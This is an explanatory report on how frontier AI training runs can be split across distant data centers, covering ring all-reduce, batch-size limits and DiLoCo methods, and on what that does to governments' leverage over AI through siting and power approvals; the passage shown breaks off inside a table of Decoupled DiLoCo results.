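# Training AI models across many sites, and what it does to governments' leverage over electricity

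## Why control of sites could give a government leverage over AI training

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are trained in data centers that draw as much electricity as a city. Building a data center of that size requires approvals for land use, environmental impact and connection to the power grid. Siting control is the power to give or refuse such approvals. A national government that held it could slow private AI laboratories down, set conditions on their work, or keep the best locations for a project of its own. This ability, called energy leverage, depends on the assumption that a training run has to happen in one place. Multi-site training, in which a single operator spreads one run over several data centers joined by high-capacity fiber, puts that assumption in doubt.

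### What a training run involves

An AI language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. The computers process a batch of data and calculate the gradient, which is the direction and amount each parameter should change to improve the model. The training software adjusts the parameters accordingly and takes the next batch. A recent frontier training run needs around 10^26 calculations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, that would take about 400 million years.

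Companies finish training in roughly 100 days because they use accelerators, chips that each perform trillions of calculations a second. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are the common kinds. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so builders pack them close together. One standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts. That is enough for about 100 American homes, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the growth of AI from public evidence.

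The stages of training differ in how much the chips need to communicate. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict a very large dataset. Each chip processes a share of the same batch, and the results normally have to be combined into one update before the next batch starts, so a slow link anywhere can hold up the whole cluster. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks such as math problems or coding jobs, a program scores the attempts, and the training software updates the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Separate copies of the model can produce attempts with little communication between them. For that reason, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* treats a run of pure pretraining as the worst case for spreading work over long distances. It predicts that much of the computing in a very large run will go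 to RL and to generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model.

### How large runs and sites have become

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. According to Ostrovsky, the average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, equivalent to a constant draw of 1.2 kilowatts. At that rate, one megawatt supplies about 830 homes and one gigawatt about 830,000. Paul reports in *Meta begins construction of $10 billion Indiana data center* (Reuters) that US grid operators use a round figure of 800,000 homes per gigawatt. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average and Seattle about 1 GW.

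Data centers' power figures are easy to compare wrongly because some count only the computing hardware ("IT power"), while others include cooling and the rest of the building, which adds 20 to 50 percent. Both kinds of figure usually describe capacity, and actual consumption tends to be 60 to 80 percent of that.

The power used to train AI models has grown fast. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on a cluster that drew 22 MW. Two years later, Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 in a data center with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. Both estimates come from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI. The paper also contains the most careful public forecast of future growth.

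Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the power needed for the largest training runs will grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, reaching 4 to 16 GW in 2030. Training compute, the total number of calculations in a run, has grown faster, at about 4.2 times a year. Power grows more slowly because hardware does 1.33 to 1.52 times as much work per unit of energy each year, and because runs get longer by an assumed 10 to 20 percent a year, which spreads the same work over more days. Dividing 4.2 by the larger pair of factors (1.52 × 1.2) gives 2.3, and dividing by the smaller pair (1.33 × 1.1) gives 2.9. The forecast also accounts for uncertainty about the compute trend.

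This forecast of demand does not model whether anyone can supply the power, and EPRI doubts the upper end of the range. A laboratory short of electricity could also use fewer chips for longer, but EPRI cites earlier work which found that a run of more than 14 or 15 months produces a worse result than one that starts later on better hardware and finishes on the same day. Stretching a 100-day run to that limit would cut its power needs by a factor of a little over four, and growth at the forecast rates would cancel that reduction in less than two years.

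The largest operating AI data center is Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's campus in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 1,246 MW, ahead of the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana (1,037 MW), and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 MW). The order at the top is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a chart from early November, still had New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 MW, and Epoch expects only about 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The scale is less doubtful, because Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America*, which draws on a separate tracker, also ranks these two campuses highest. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3 times a year, which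 is near the lower end of the forecast for training runs.

The largest site limits how much power one run can draw in one place, but the actual run may be much smaller because companies can share a site. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), and few outsiders know how they divide it.

That ceiling looks high enough for the next two years. EPRI expects the largest training runs to need 1 to 2 GW by 2028, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW of IT power that year. But even the low end of the 2030 range, 4 GW, exceeds the capacity of every campus on Epoch's list of sites under construction. Some developers have talked about larger campuses, including Crusoe, which builds data centers for AI companies and says it designed its Wyoming campus to grow to 10 GW.

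### The approvals a site needs, and who gives them

In the United States, developers have no single office to apply to for approval. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), subtitled "No single agency approves a data center", lists about ten bodies with some part in the process. Across the country, four kinds of bodies have leverage over sites.

| Holder | Main levers | Main limit |
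|---|---|---|
| County or city | Land use, zoning, building permits | The US state can override it |
| US state | Air and water permits, rules for retail electricity, statewide bans, laws that bind counties | Its authority ends at its border |
| Utility or grid operator | Technical studies, place in the queue, timing of new lines | It applies rules that regulators approve |
| National government | Interstate transmission, wholesale power, nuclear licenses, gas pipelines, federal land | Siting on private land is mostly a state and local matter |

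A county has the most leverage when a project needs new zoning. In Utah, officials check a plan that already fits the zoning rules against existing standards, and they have little room to refuse it just because they dislike it. Rezoning is a political decision, and outcomes vary. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the commission of Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously this spring to advance a 40,000-acre data center over local protests, while other communities have enacted bans.

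US states can take decisions about data centers away from counties. West Virginia now forbids counties to limit data centers "in any way", while New York's governor signed an executive order that temporarily halts new data center construction across the state. More routinely, states control air permits for on-site generators and, through their utility commissions, the terms on which large customers buy power. The law firm Pillsbury lists retail rates, local grid connections, utility planning and the siting of infrastructure as long-established areas of state authority.

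The grid connection is the approved link through which a site may draw up to a stated number of megawatts. A utility or regional grid operator has to work out whether its lines and power plants can carry the extra load, and what it must build if they can't. These bodies mostly control how soon a site can connect. Requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months to process, according to Epoch's 2025 account, while the data center itself can be built in about two years. But in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national regulator of the power grid, told the major regional grid operators to overhaul their connection procedures within 60 days, according to MyCNR's *Federal, State Regulatory Changes Accelerating Power Approvals for Data Center Developers*.

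A developer can avoid some approvals by generating power on site, but it then needs an air permit for the turbines. It can also choose among jurisdictions. SpaceXAI placed gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch suggests it may have done so to get faster approval.

The US federal government has limited power to block a data center directly. Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) finds no universal federal permit for data centers. Federal approval is required for particular parts of a project: a nuclear reactor, an interstate gas pipeline, work in protected waters, or anything on federal land. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while the Federal Power Act reserves retail sales, local distribution and most siting to the states, as JD Supra's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data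 Centers and Large Load Interconnections* explains. Pillsbury reports that when FERC asked for comment on a proposal for connecting very large customers, the states responded that it intruded on their authority. The federal government is also currently trying to speed up construction, and a July 2025 executive order calls for faster federal permits for data centers and their power supply and encourages building on federal land. A later administration could use the same control over federal land to reserve a location for a public project.

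### The leverage argument

Set out as premises, the case for energy leverage is short:

1. A frontier training run needs one very large site.
2. Few places can power such a site.
3. A government decides who gets those places.
4. So a government can hold back private laboratories by refusing them a place, or give a public project a lead by reserving one for it.

History supports the first premise. Companies have usually trained each frontier model in a single data center, and they are still building gigawatt campuses, which suggests that having a lot of capacity in one place is valuable.

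A 2024 statement by John Ketchum, who runs NextEra, the largest US utility, supports the second premise. He said that some locations could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". Physical limits also support it. The largest US power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW, and the country's biggest long-distance transmission corridors carry 6 to 7 GW each. Power is also scarcer in some countries than in others. Epoch expected AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of US generating capacity and 2.5 percent of China's, but half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's.

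The third premise treats "a government" as one actor, which is far from American practice, as the table above shows. It also assumes, without saying so, that a refused laboratory has nowhere else to go, in another county or another country, and that the sites it already runs are too small for the next model. Enforcement would be fairly easy. Large cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where it is visible to satellites, so a company could hardly build a gigawatt campus in secret.

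Training across many sites can weaken this leverage because each site needs less power. If a 4 GW run can use ten sites of 400 MW, developers can choose from far more places, since many more can supply 400 MW than 4 GW. Epoch has sketched a 10 GW run over 23 sites beside existing gas plants in the eastern United States, and Google has trained Gemini models across data centers in separate metropolitan areas. How much this weakens a government's refusal depends on the distance between sites. Sites twenty miles apart might be outside a single county board's control but still depend on the same utility and US state. Sites a thousand miles apart could be in different grid regions and states but still be subject to the same national government.

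### Multi-site training and internet training

Writers use "decentralized training" for two arrangements with very different politics. In multi-site training, one operator controls all the chips, builds or leases each campus, and pays for dedicated fiber between them. In internet training, independent contributors lend their own computers and connect them over ordinary internet lines. The methods overlap because both have distant groups of chips process separate shares of the data and then combine the results.

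They differ in scale because of their network links. Epoch calculates that a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could send the gradients of a model with at most 560 million parameters in under a second. For its hypothetical 10 GW training run, with a model of 72 trillion parameters, it assumes fiber links 600,000 times as fast. EPRI notes that the projects that join computers around the world have trained models far smaller than frontier models.

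A government's control over siting depends more on who owns the hardware than on speed. The operator of a multi-site network still has to request several hundred megawatts at each campus, so it must deal with a zoning board, a utility and a state regulator everywhere it builds. A contributor to internet training may be using a machine that somebody installed and connected years ago for another purpose. If so, there is no application for any authority to refuse.

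## How one training run is divided between distant sites

Frontier models are too large to fit on one accelerator, so engineers divide the work among many chips even inside a single building. They combine several methods of dividing it, some of which need far more communication than others. A run can span sites hundreds of kilometers apart if the long links carry only the least frequent exchanges.

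### How a cluster shares out the work

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer multiplies the numbers representing the token by large tables of parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, only a few of which process each token.

There are five common ways to split this work. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard University and Meta, describes how Meta arranges them for runs on about 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. A "zone" here is a section of one building with its own fast network.

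| Type | How it divides the work | When chips exchange data | Where Meta places it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Splits the multiplications inside a layer | Within every layer | Inside a zone |
| Context parallelism | Splits a long text into stretches | Within every layer | Inside a zone |
| Expert parallelism | Puts different experts on different chips | At every layer that has experts | Inside a zone |
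| Pipeline parallelism | Gives each group of chips some of the layers | Whenever part of a batch moves to the next group | Between zones |
| Data parallelism | Gives each group a full copy of the model and a share of the batch | Once or twice per batch | Between buildings |

Large runs usually combine several of these types of parallelism. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on pretraining over the internet, Meta used every type except expert parallelism to train Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs. DeepSeek-V3's developers used 64-way expert parallelism and no tensor parallelism.

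Meta divides the training run according to the delays in its network. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a message takes 7 times as long between racks in one zone as between two GPUs in the same rack, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. Data parallelism runs into that delay much less often than tensor parallelism, which would run into it in every layer.

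Pipeline parallelism is the main alternative for long links. To keep every group of layers busy, engineers split the batch into small portions, called microbatches, and process them in sequence. If two neighboring groups are in different buildings, each microbatch requires at least two transfers between them, one of intermediate results going forward and one of gradients coming back. With data parallelism, the traffic between buildings does not depend on the number of microbatches. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on a 17-billion-parameter model, using 64 GPUs and giving the links between buildings a sixteenth of the bandwidth the GPUs could use. Data parallelism was 28 percent faster in this test, but at most 7 percent faster in their simulation of a 100,000-GPU run.

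The result was the opposite for mixture-of-experts models. With 128 experts and equally scarce bandwidth, pipeline parallelism was 49 percent faster than data parallelism, because data parallelism has to send gradients for every expert, while a pipeline only sends results for the tokens passing through. This matters because developers increasingly use mixture-of-experts designs for large models. An operator with fast links can still use data parallelism for such a model, but one with slow links might do better with a pipeline.

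### One step, from batch to update

Suppose three sites hold identical copies of a model. The operator gives each site a share of the next batch in proportion to its computing power. Each site runs its share through the model, compares the predictions with the actual text, and works backward through the layers to calculate a local gradient, which is as large as the model.

The sites now need an average of their gradients, weighted by the sizes of their shares. If the sites processed b₁, b₂ and b₃ tokens out of a batch of B, and calculated the gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃, the gradient for the whole batch is:

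g = (b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + b₃g₃) / B

The combined gradient is the same, apart from rounding, as the one a single site would have calculated from the whole batch. An operation called all-reduce gives every site this combined result. In a common version, ring all-reduce, each site exchanges data only with its neighbors.

Suppose three sites, A, B and C, are linked in a ring, and each cuts its gradient into three pieces. A sends its first piece to B, which adds its own first piece and passes the sum to C. C adds its own, which completes the total for the first piece. At the same time, B starts the second piece around the ring and C starts the third, so every link is busy. After two rounds, each site holds the finished total for one piece. In two more rounds, the sites pass these totals around the ring until each has all three. With N sites, this takes 2(N − 1) rounds.

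Every site then makes the same update to its copy of the model. The copies remain identical, and the next batch can begin. Li and colleagues limited their study to methods of this kind, which are mathematically equivalent to training in one cluster. An operator who splits a run this way may lose time but should get the same model. (DiLoCo and similar methods, which let sites train alone for many steps, give up this equivalence to reduce the traffic.)

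### How long the exchange takes

The time for one exchange is approximately:

synchronization time = latency + bits sent / bandwidth

Latency depends mainly on distance. Light travels through standard optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so each 1,000 km adds 5 milliseconds (ms). Adding more fiber doesn't reduce this delay, but hollow-core fiber, in which light travels faster, cuts it by about a third. The time needed to transmit the gradient depends on the gradient's size and the capacity of the links, so an operator can reduce it by buying more capacity.

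Some of the synchronization time can overlap with computation. The backward calculation starts with the last layer, so a site can send that layer's gradient while it is still working on the earlier ones. With perfect overlap, synchronization would lengthen a run only if it took longer than the computation. But a site that adds up gradients over many microbatches gets the final totals only during the last one, which leaves less computation for synchronization to overlap with.

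### Why sites can't just synchronize less often

If each exchange takes a fixed time, an operator would want to process as many tokens as possible between exchanges. The limit is the critical batch size, the point beyond which a larger batch brings little further benefit.

A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of the gradient. While batches are small, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps without requiring more data. Later on, the extra tokens mostly repeat information that the batch already contains. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, express the trade-off with an equation for D, the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given quality with batch size B. Since the number of steps, S, is D divided by B, a second equation follows from it:

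D = Dmin × (1 + B / Bcrit)

S = Smin × (1 + Bcrit / B)

Dmin and Smin are the lowest possible numbers of tokens and steps, and Bcrit, the critical batch size, is Dmin divided by Smin. At the critical size, a run needs twice the minimum of both. Quadrupling the batch from there would cut the number of steps by 38 percent but require 150 percent more tokens, and therefore 150 percent more computing.

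Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. A developer who quadruples the data can therefore only double the batch, so the run needs twice as many steps. Finishing in the same 100 days then requires each step to take half as long.

### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example

In October 2025, Epoch AI combined these factors for its hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 sites. The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs, working at 30 percent of their theoretical speed, and train the 72-trillion-parameter model on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. The model is a mixture of experts that uses 4 trillion parameters for each token, but Epoch counts the gradients for all 72 trillion.

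The calculation goes as follows:

1. Extrapolating from Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. The run therefore needs about 1.8 million steps, and 100 days allows about 4.8 seconds for each.
2. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million billion bits). Links carrying 6 petabits per second (Pbps) in each direction can send that in about 190 ms.
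3. The sites form a ring 4,800 km long, which adds 24 ms. Switching equipment adds less than 1 ms in total.
4. One synchronization takes about 220 ms, or just under 5 percent of the computing time. With no overlap at all, the run would last up to five days longer.

The run would need six petabits per second of bandwidth to meet Epoch's 5 percent target. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch considers such a network affordable, at less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

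Epoch counts the latency of only one trip around the ring, although the standard method has two phases and sends data around almost twice. Epoch's version sends partial sums from both ends of the chain of sites toward the middle, then sends the total back out, which takes N − 1 rounds instead of 2(N − 1). The standard method would raise the latency from 24 ms to about 48 ms. It wouldn't increase the time spent sending bits as long as half of the gradient traveled each way around the ring, so the total would be 240 ms, still about 5 percent. If all the data went in one direction, each link would have to carry twice as much that way, and the figure would be 9 percent.

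The table applies the formula to this and several other changes, one at a time.

| Change to Epoch AI's example | Computation per batch | Synchronization | Extra training time without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 s | 0.22 s | 5% |
| Two passes of the ring, data going both ways | 4.8 s | 0.24 s | 5% |
| Two passes, data going one way | 4.8 s | 0.43 s | 9% |
| Ring of 20,000 km | 4.8 s | 0.29 s | 6% |
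| One tenth of the bandwidth (0.6 Pbps) | 4.8 s | 1.9 s | about 40% |
| Bandwidth of the MAREA cable (0.2 Pbps) | 4.8 s | 5.8 s | about 120% |
| GPUs at 55% of theoretical speed | 2.6 s | 0.22 s | 8% |
| Batch of 360 million tokens | 1.5 s | 0.22 s | 14% |
| Batch of 63 million tokens | 0.27 s | 0.22 s | about 80% |

Bandwidth between sites matters much more than distance. Making the ring four times longer, enough to include sites on another continent, adds less than two percentage points. An operator could therefore, in principle, place sites in different countries, but it would need very high-capacity links between them. If an ocean crossing had only the capacity of one existing cable, the run would take more than twice as long.

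This also explains why some researchers reject the idea. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) calls ordinary synchronous training infeasible over wide-area networks because the exchange becomes the bottleneck. But it assumes long links with low capacity, as in the MAREA row, while Epoch assumes that the operator builds its own links.

### How solid is the batch size?

Much of the result depends on the figure of 1.1 billion tokens, which is extrapolated from much smaller training runs. One of the larger models in the study by Bergsma and colleagues had 3.3 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, while Epoch's example uses 20,000 times as many. Developers trained DeepSeek-V3, a large model, with batches of at most 63 million tokens. Li and colleagues put the critical batch size for recent models at "tens of millions" of tokens.

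Those models had much less data, so their smaller batches don't contradict the extrapolation. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on more than 30 trillion tokens. Under the square-root rule, going from 30 trillion to 2,000 trillion tokens would multiply the batch size by about eight, from tens of millions to hundreds of millions.

Bergsma and colleagues also quote a competing formula, by Zhang and colleagues, which gives a critical batch size of about 360 million tokens for Epoch's dataset. The results differ partly because the definitions do. Zhang and colleagues define the critical size as the point where a run needs 20 percent more tokens than the minimum, whereas at Bergsma's critical size it needs 100 percent more. With a 20 percent limit, Bergsma's equation gives a batch of 220 million tokens, fairly close to Zhang's figure. The batch size an operator can use therefore depends heavily on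 how much extra computing they will accept in order to synchronize less often.

Epoch doesn't count the extra tokens as a disadvantage of dispersal. That seems mostly fair, because a single campus with 3.7 million GPUs would also benefit from large batches. Even a batch of 1.1 billion tokens is only about 300 tokens per GPU.

More recent papers disagree about the underlying theory. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measures the critical size differently, by starting several short runs with different batch sizes from the same partly trained model, and finds a consistent trend across model sizes. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a new scaling law that treats steps and batch size separately, and its results match earlier findings on the critical size. But *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the theory fails under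 a now common training schedule that keeps the size of the updates constant for most of the run.

Zhou and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with different batch sizes. Small batches needed less data early in training, as the theory predicts, but larger batches needed less data later, so they concluded that the best batch size grows during a run. In a test on a larger model, a batch that rose in stages from 2 million to 6 million tokens gave better results than a fixed 4 million. A multi-site run that followed this pattern would synchronize often at the start and less often later, when most of the computing happens. Large batches might also be less wasteful than the older equation implies. However, the largest batch they used to fit their formula had 7.5 million tokens, about 1/150 the size of Epoch's.

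If the usable batch turned out to be 360 million tokens, the operator could keep the delay to 5 percent by increasing bandwidth to about 22 Pbps per link. Two such links would use all the external network ports on the servers at the smallest site, which Epoch estimates could carry about 44 Pbps in total. Special network equipment that adds up the gradients outside the GPU servers could relieve this limit. But below about 110 million tokens per batch, no amount of bandwidth would be enough unless communication overlapped with computing, because the 24 ms of latency alone would exceed 5 percent of the computing time.

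### Utilization and hardware failures

Thirty percent utilization is ordinary, as the runs in Epoch's database range from 17 to 55 percent. Higher utilization makes synchronization a larger share of the total time, because the GPUs finish each batch sooner but wait just as long for the exchange. At 55 percent, synchronization would add 8 percent, but the run would still finish much sooner because the computing would take 55 days instead of 100. At 17 percent, synchronization would add less than 3 percent.

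Keeping 3.7 million GPUs running may be the harder problem. Salpekar and colleagues report that a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. In ordinary synchronous training, one failure stops the whole run, and restarting takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 44 percent of the time for training. At the same failure rate per GPU, Epoch's cluster would have a failure about every 29 seconds and would never finish restarting.

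With data parallelism, a failure need not stop the whole run. Meta divides its cluster into replicas, each a full copy of the model on thousands of GPUs, and when one replica fails, the others continue without it. The failed replica later copies the current parameters from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero until it has caught up. Salpekar and colleagues estimate from a test with 98,000 GPUs that this raises the productive share of time to 80 percent. A single 10 GW campus would need a similar method, so failures alone are not an argument against dispersal. But they do mean that Epoch's 30 percent depends on such methods working at nearly 40 times the scale of Meta's test.

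Meta's normal training steps take about 20 seconds, so Epoch's sites would have to synchronize about four times as often.

### Keeping most of the traffic inside each site

The calculation also depends on keeping tensor parallelism within each site. Neighboring sites in the ring would be about 210 km apart on average, or 1 ms by fiber. If tensor parallelism had to send data that distance once in each of 100 layers, every pass through the model would take a tenth of a second longer, and a batch contains many passes.

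Traffic within a site is also substantial, because a site would hold several copies of the model and have to add up their gradients before sending one total to its neighbors. Epoch AI assumes that engineers have solved coordination inside a site. The smallest site it considers could spare the capacity for two links of 6 Pbps, which would take about a quarter of the 44 Pbps available.

Skipping this local addition can slow training. In one simulation by Li and colleagues, groups of 1,024 GPUs exchanged gradients in a ring, and training slowed sharply when the delay between buildings reached 1 ms. Each message was so small that the network was idle most of the time. In a separate hardware test with scarce bandwidth, they first combined gradients within groups of GPUs, which made training 7 percent faster but used more memory.

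The same effect explains the most pessimistic result in the recent literature. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) simulated training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 8,192 GPUs in two data centers. Training took about 26 times as long with the centers 1,000 km apart as with them 0.3 km apart, and the paper recommends distances of 10 to 100 km. The researchers, who work for the optical fiber maker Corning, also found that hollow-core fiber reduces the slowdown to about 17 times.

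Epoch's example has a ring nearly five times as long and a penalty of 5 percent. The difference comes mainly from how often training has to wait for a signal to travel. Papavasileiou and colleagues had the data centers synchronize layer by layer, to overlap communication with computation, and every exchange added a wait. As a rough illustration, GPT-3's gradient is about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which the simulated link could carry in 3.5 seconds. Sending it over 1,000 km as one continuous stream adds 5 ms. Sending it as 3,500 pieces of 100 megabytes, each waiting for the previous one to arrive, would add 17.5 seconds. Overlap therefore helps only if the software can keep many pieces in transit at once. Papavasileiou and colleagues also found that the penalty was smaller for larger models, because each layer gave the GPUs more to compute while the data traveled.

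Li and colleagues simulated distances closer to those between Epoch's sites. They modeled a 100,000-GPU run with data parallelism between buildings and raised the delay on the links from 0.05 ms to 1 ms, equivalent to about 200 km of fiber. Each step took 7 percent longer. When the network also lost one packet of data in 5,000, each step took 30 percent longer, because the equipment had to resend the missing packet and everything sent after it. Epoch allows for only about one retransmission per synchronization, which adds roughly a millisecond. That allowance might be realistic for dedicated fiber with plenty of spare capacity, but Li and colleagues report that packet loss between Meta's regions is more than 20 times as high as inside a building.

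Tests on real hardware linked two groups of GPUs through spools of fiber up to 500 km long. For most message sizes, exchange time rose in proportion to distance, as the formula predicts. The exception was a 2-gigabyte all-reduce among 16 GPUs, which engineers had to tune by hand once the fiber was longer than 100 km.

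## Training methods that exchange less data between sites

When the links between sites are too slow to exchange full gradients after every batch, an operator can let each site train alone for a while and then exchange only the accumulated change. The best-known methods for this are the DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) family, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. DiLoCo can cut traffic a hundredfold, but the result differs from training at one site, and researchers disagree about how much worse the model gets.

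### How DiLoCo works

Suppose M sites start with identical parameters, θ. One round of DiLoCo goes as follows:

1. Each site trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. It uses an ordinary training algorithm, usually one called AdamW, as its "inner optimizer".
2. Site m subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones: Δₘ = θ − θₘ. Researchers call this difference the outer gradient, and it is as large as the model.
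3. The sites add up their outer gradients and divide by M, which gives the average, Δ.
4. An "outer optimizer" uses Δ to update θ, and every site starts the next round from the result, θ′.

The simplest outer optimizer would subtract Δ from θ, which amounts to averaging the sites' parameters. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, which also keeps a running total, v, of earlier changes:

v′ = μv + Δ

θ′ = θ − η(Δ + μv′)

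The constant μ sets how much of the old total survives into the next round, and η sets the size of the update. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) used 0.9 for μ and 0.8 for η. Momentum amplifies changes that point the same way round after round, while changes that keep reversing cancel out. DiLoCo's inventors found that momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

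If each round had only one step of plain gradient descent and the sites averaged the results, DiLoCo would be identical to synchronous training. With more steps, the sites' parameters diverge, because each site calculates its second gradient from parameters that no other site has. Averaging them produces a model that no site trained. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) analyze a simplified case and find an upper limit on the average squared distance between two sites' parameters. The limit is proportional to H, the number of steps between exchanges.

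### Lowering the peak as well as the total

The sites exchange the whole model once every H steps instead of at every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original study raised H to 500 with only a small loss of quality. Peak traffic does not fall, because each site sends as much data in an exchange as it would in ordinary training. The link is idle for most of the round, and then each site has to wait for the average to come back before it can continue.

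The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet. Contributors trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing. Synchronizing took up about 16 percent of their time, even though they exchanged data only once every 100 steps and sent only 8 bits per parameter.

Streaming DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2025, divides the model into fragments that the sites exchange at different times. If there are 24 fragments and each is exchanged every 24 steps, the sites exchange fragment 1 at steps 1, 25 and 49, fragment 2 at steps 2, 26 and 50, and so on. They send as much data in total as if they exchanged the whole model every 24 steps, but the largest single transfer is only about a twenty-fourth of the model. The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit and incorporate the result a few steps later.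 Streaming DiLoCo can also send the data as 4-bit numbers, and according to Epoch AI, it then needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism.

Compression soon reaches a limit. In a Google test on a 2-billion-parameter model, compressing from 16 bits to 4 raised the prediction error by 0.09 percent, while compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent.

In Epoch's 10 GW example, sending a twenty-fourth of the gradient during each 4.8-second step would require links of about 10 terabits per second, a twentieth of the capacity of the MAREA transatlantic cable. Epoch assumed six petabits per second. Of this 600-fold reduction, a factor of 24 comes from exchanging each parameter less often, and a factor of 25 comes from letting each transfer last a whole step instead of the twenty-fifth of a step that Epoch allowed. This estimate is only arithmetic, because no published test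 of DiLoCo comes close to the example's 72 trillion parameters.

The drawback of the background transfers is that each site applies an update that is already a few steps old. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues at Pluralis Research, a company that works on training models over the internet, propose a method that avoids this. The sites average their parameters in the background while they calculate the next change, then apply that change to the averaged parameters. Each site calculates its change from slightly different parameters, but the change is never out of date.

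They also tested "gossip", in which random pairs of sites average with each other. In standard DiLoCo, every site has to wait for the slowest link, and one broken link can abort the whole exchange. With gossip, a failed link only makes one pair miss that round. For M sites, one round of gossip leaves on average (M − 2) / (2(M − 1)) of the squared disagreement between sites, which is 43 percent for eight sites. On models of up to about a billion parameters, these methods kept the GPUs much busier than DiLoCo did, and training progress ranged from roughly comparable to nearly identical.

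### Decoupled DiLoCo

In Streaming DiLoCo, a site with slow or broken hardware still delays the others. In April 2026, a Google team removed this dependence in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Their method divides the accelerators into "learners", which each hold a full copy of the model and train on their own data. A central program, the "syncer", keeps the shared version of the model. It does only simple arithmetic, so it runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than accelerators.

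In Google's tests the model had 24 fragments, and each one had a turn every 24 steps:

1. A learner takes a training step. For each fragment, it counts the steps it has taken and the tokens it has processed since its last update. It sends these counts to the syncer and carries on training.
2. When a fragment's turn comes, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, have reported. In most tests the quorum was one.
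3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer for more learners. This is the grace window.
4. The syncer collects the fragment from every learner that has reported, combines the changes and applies Nesterov momentum.
5. It sends out the new fragment, and each learner overwrites its own version when the new one arrives. A learner that has stalled catches up later.

The syncer sets the length of the grace window by working out how much time is left before the fragment is due:

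slack = τ × step time − (time to reach quorum + time to synchronize)

Here τ is the number of steps a fragment may spend in transit, which was two in Google's tests. If a step takes 5 seconds, the quorum 1 second and the exchange 4 seconds, the slack is 5 seconds. The syncer can wait for a fixed share of that, such as 4 seconds, without delaying anyone.

Google tested the window on a 2-billion-parameter model, with eight learners running on two generations of its TPU chips. The slowest learners were 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10 percent of random variation.

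| Rule for the syncer | Goodput | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one learner, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one learner, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

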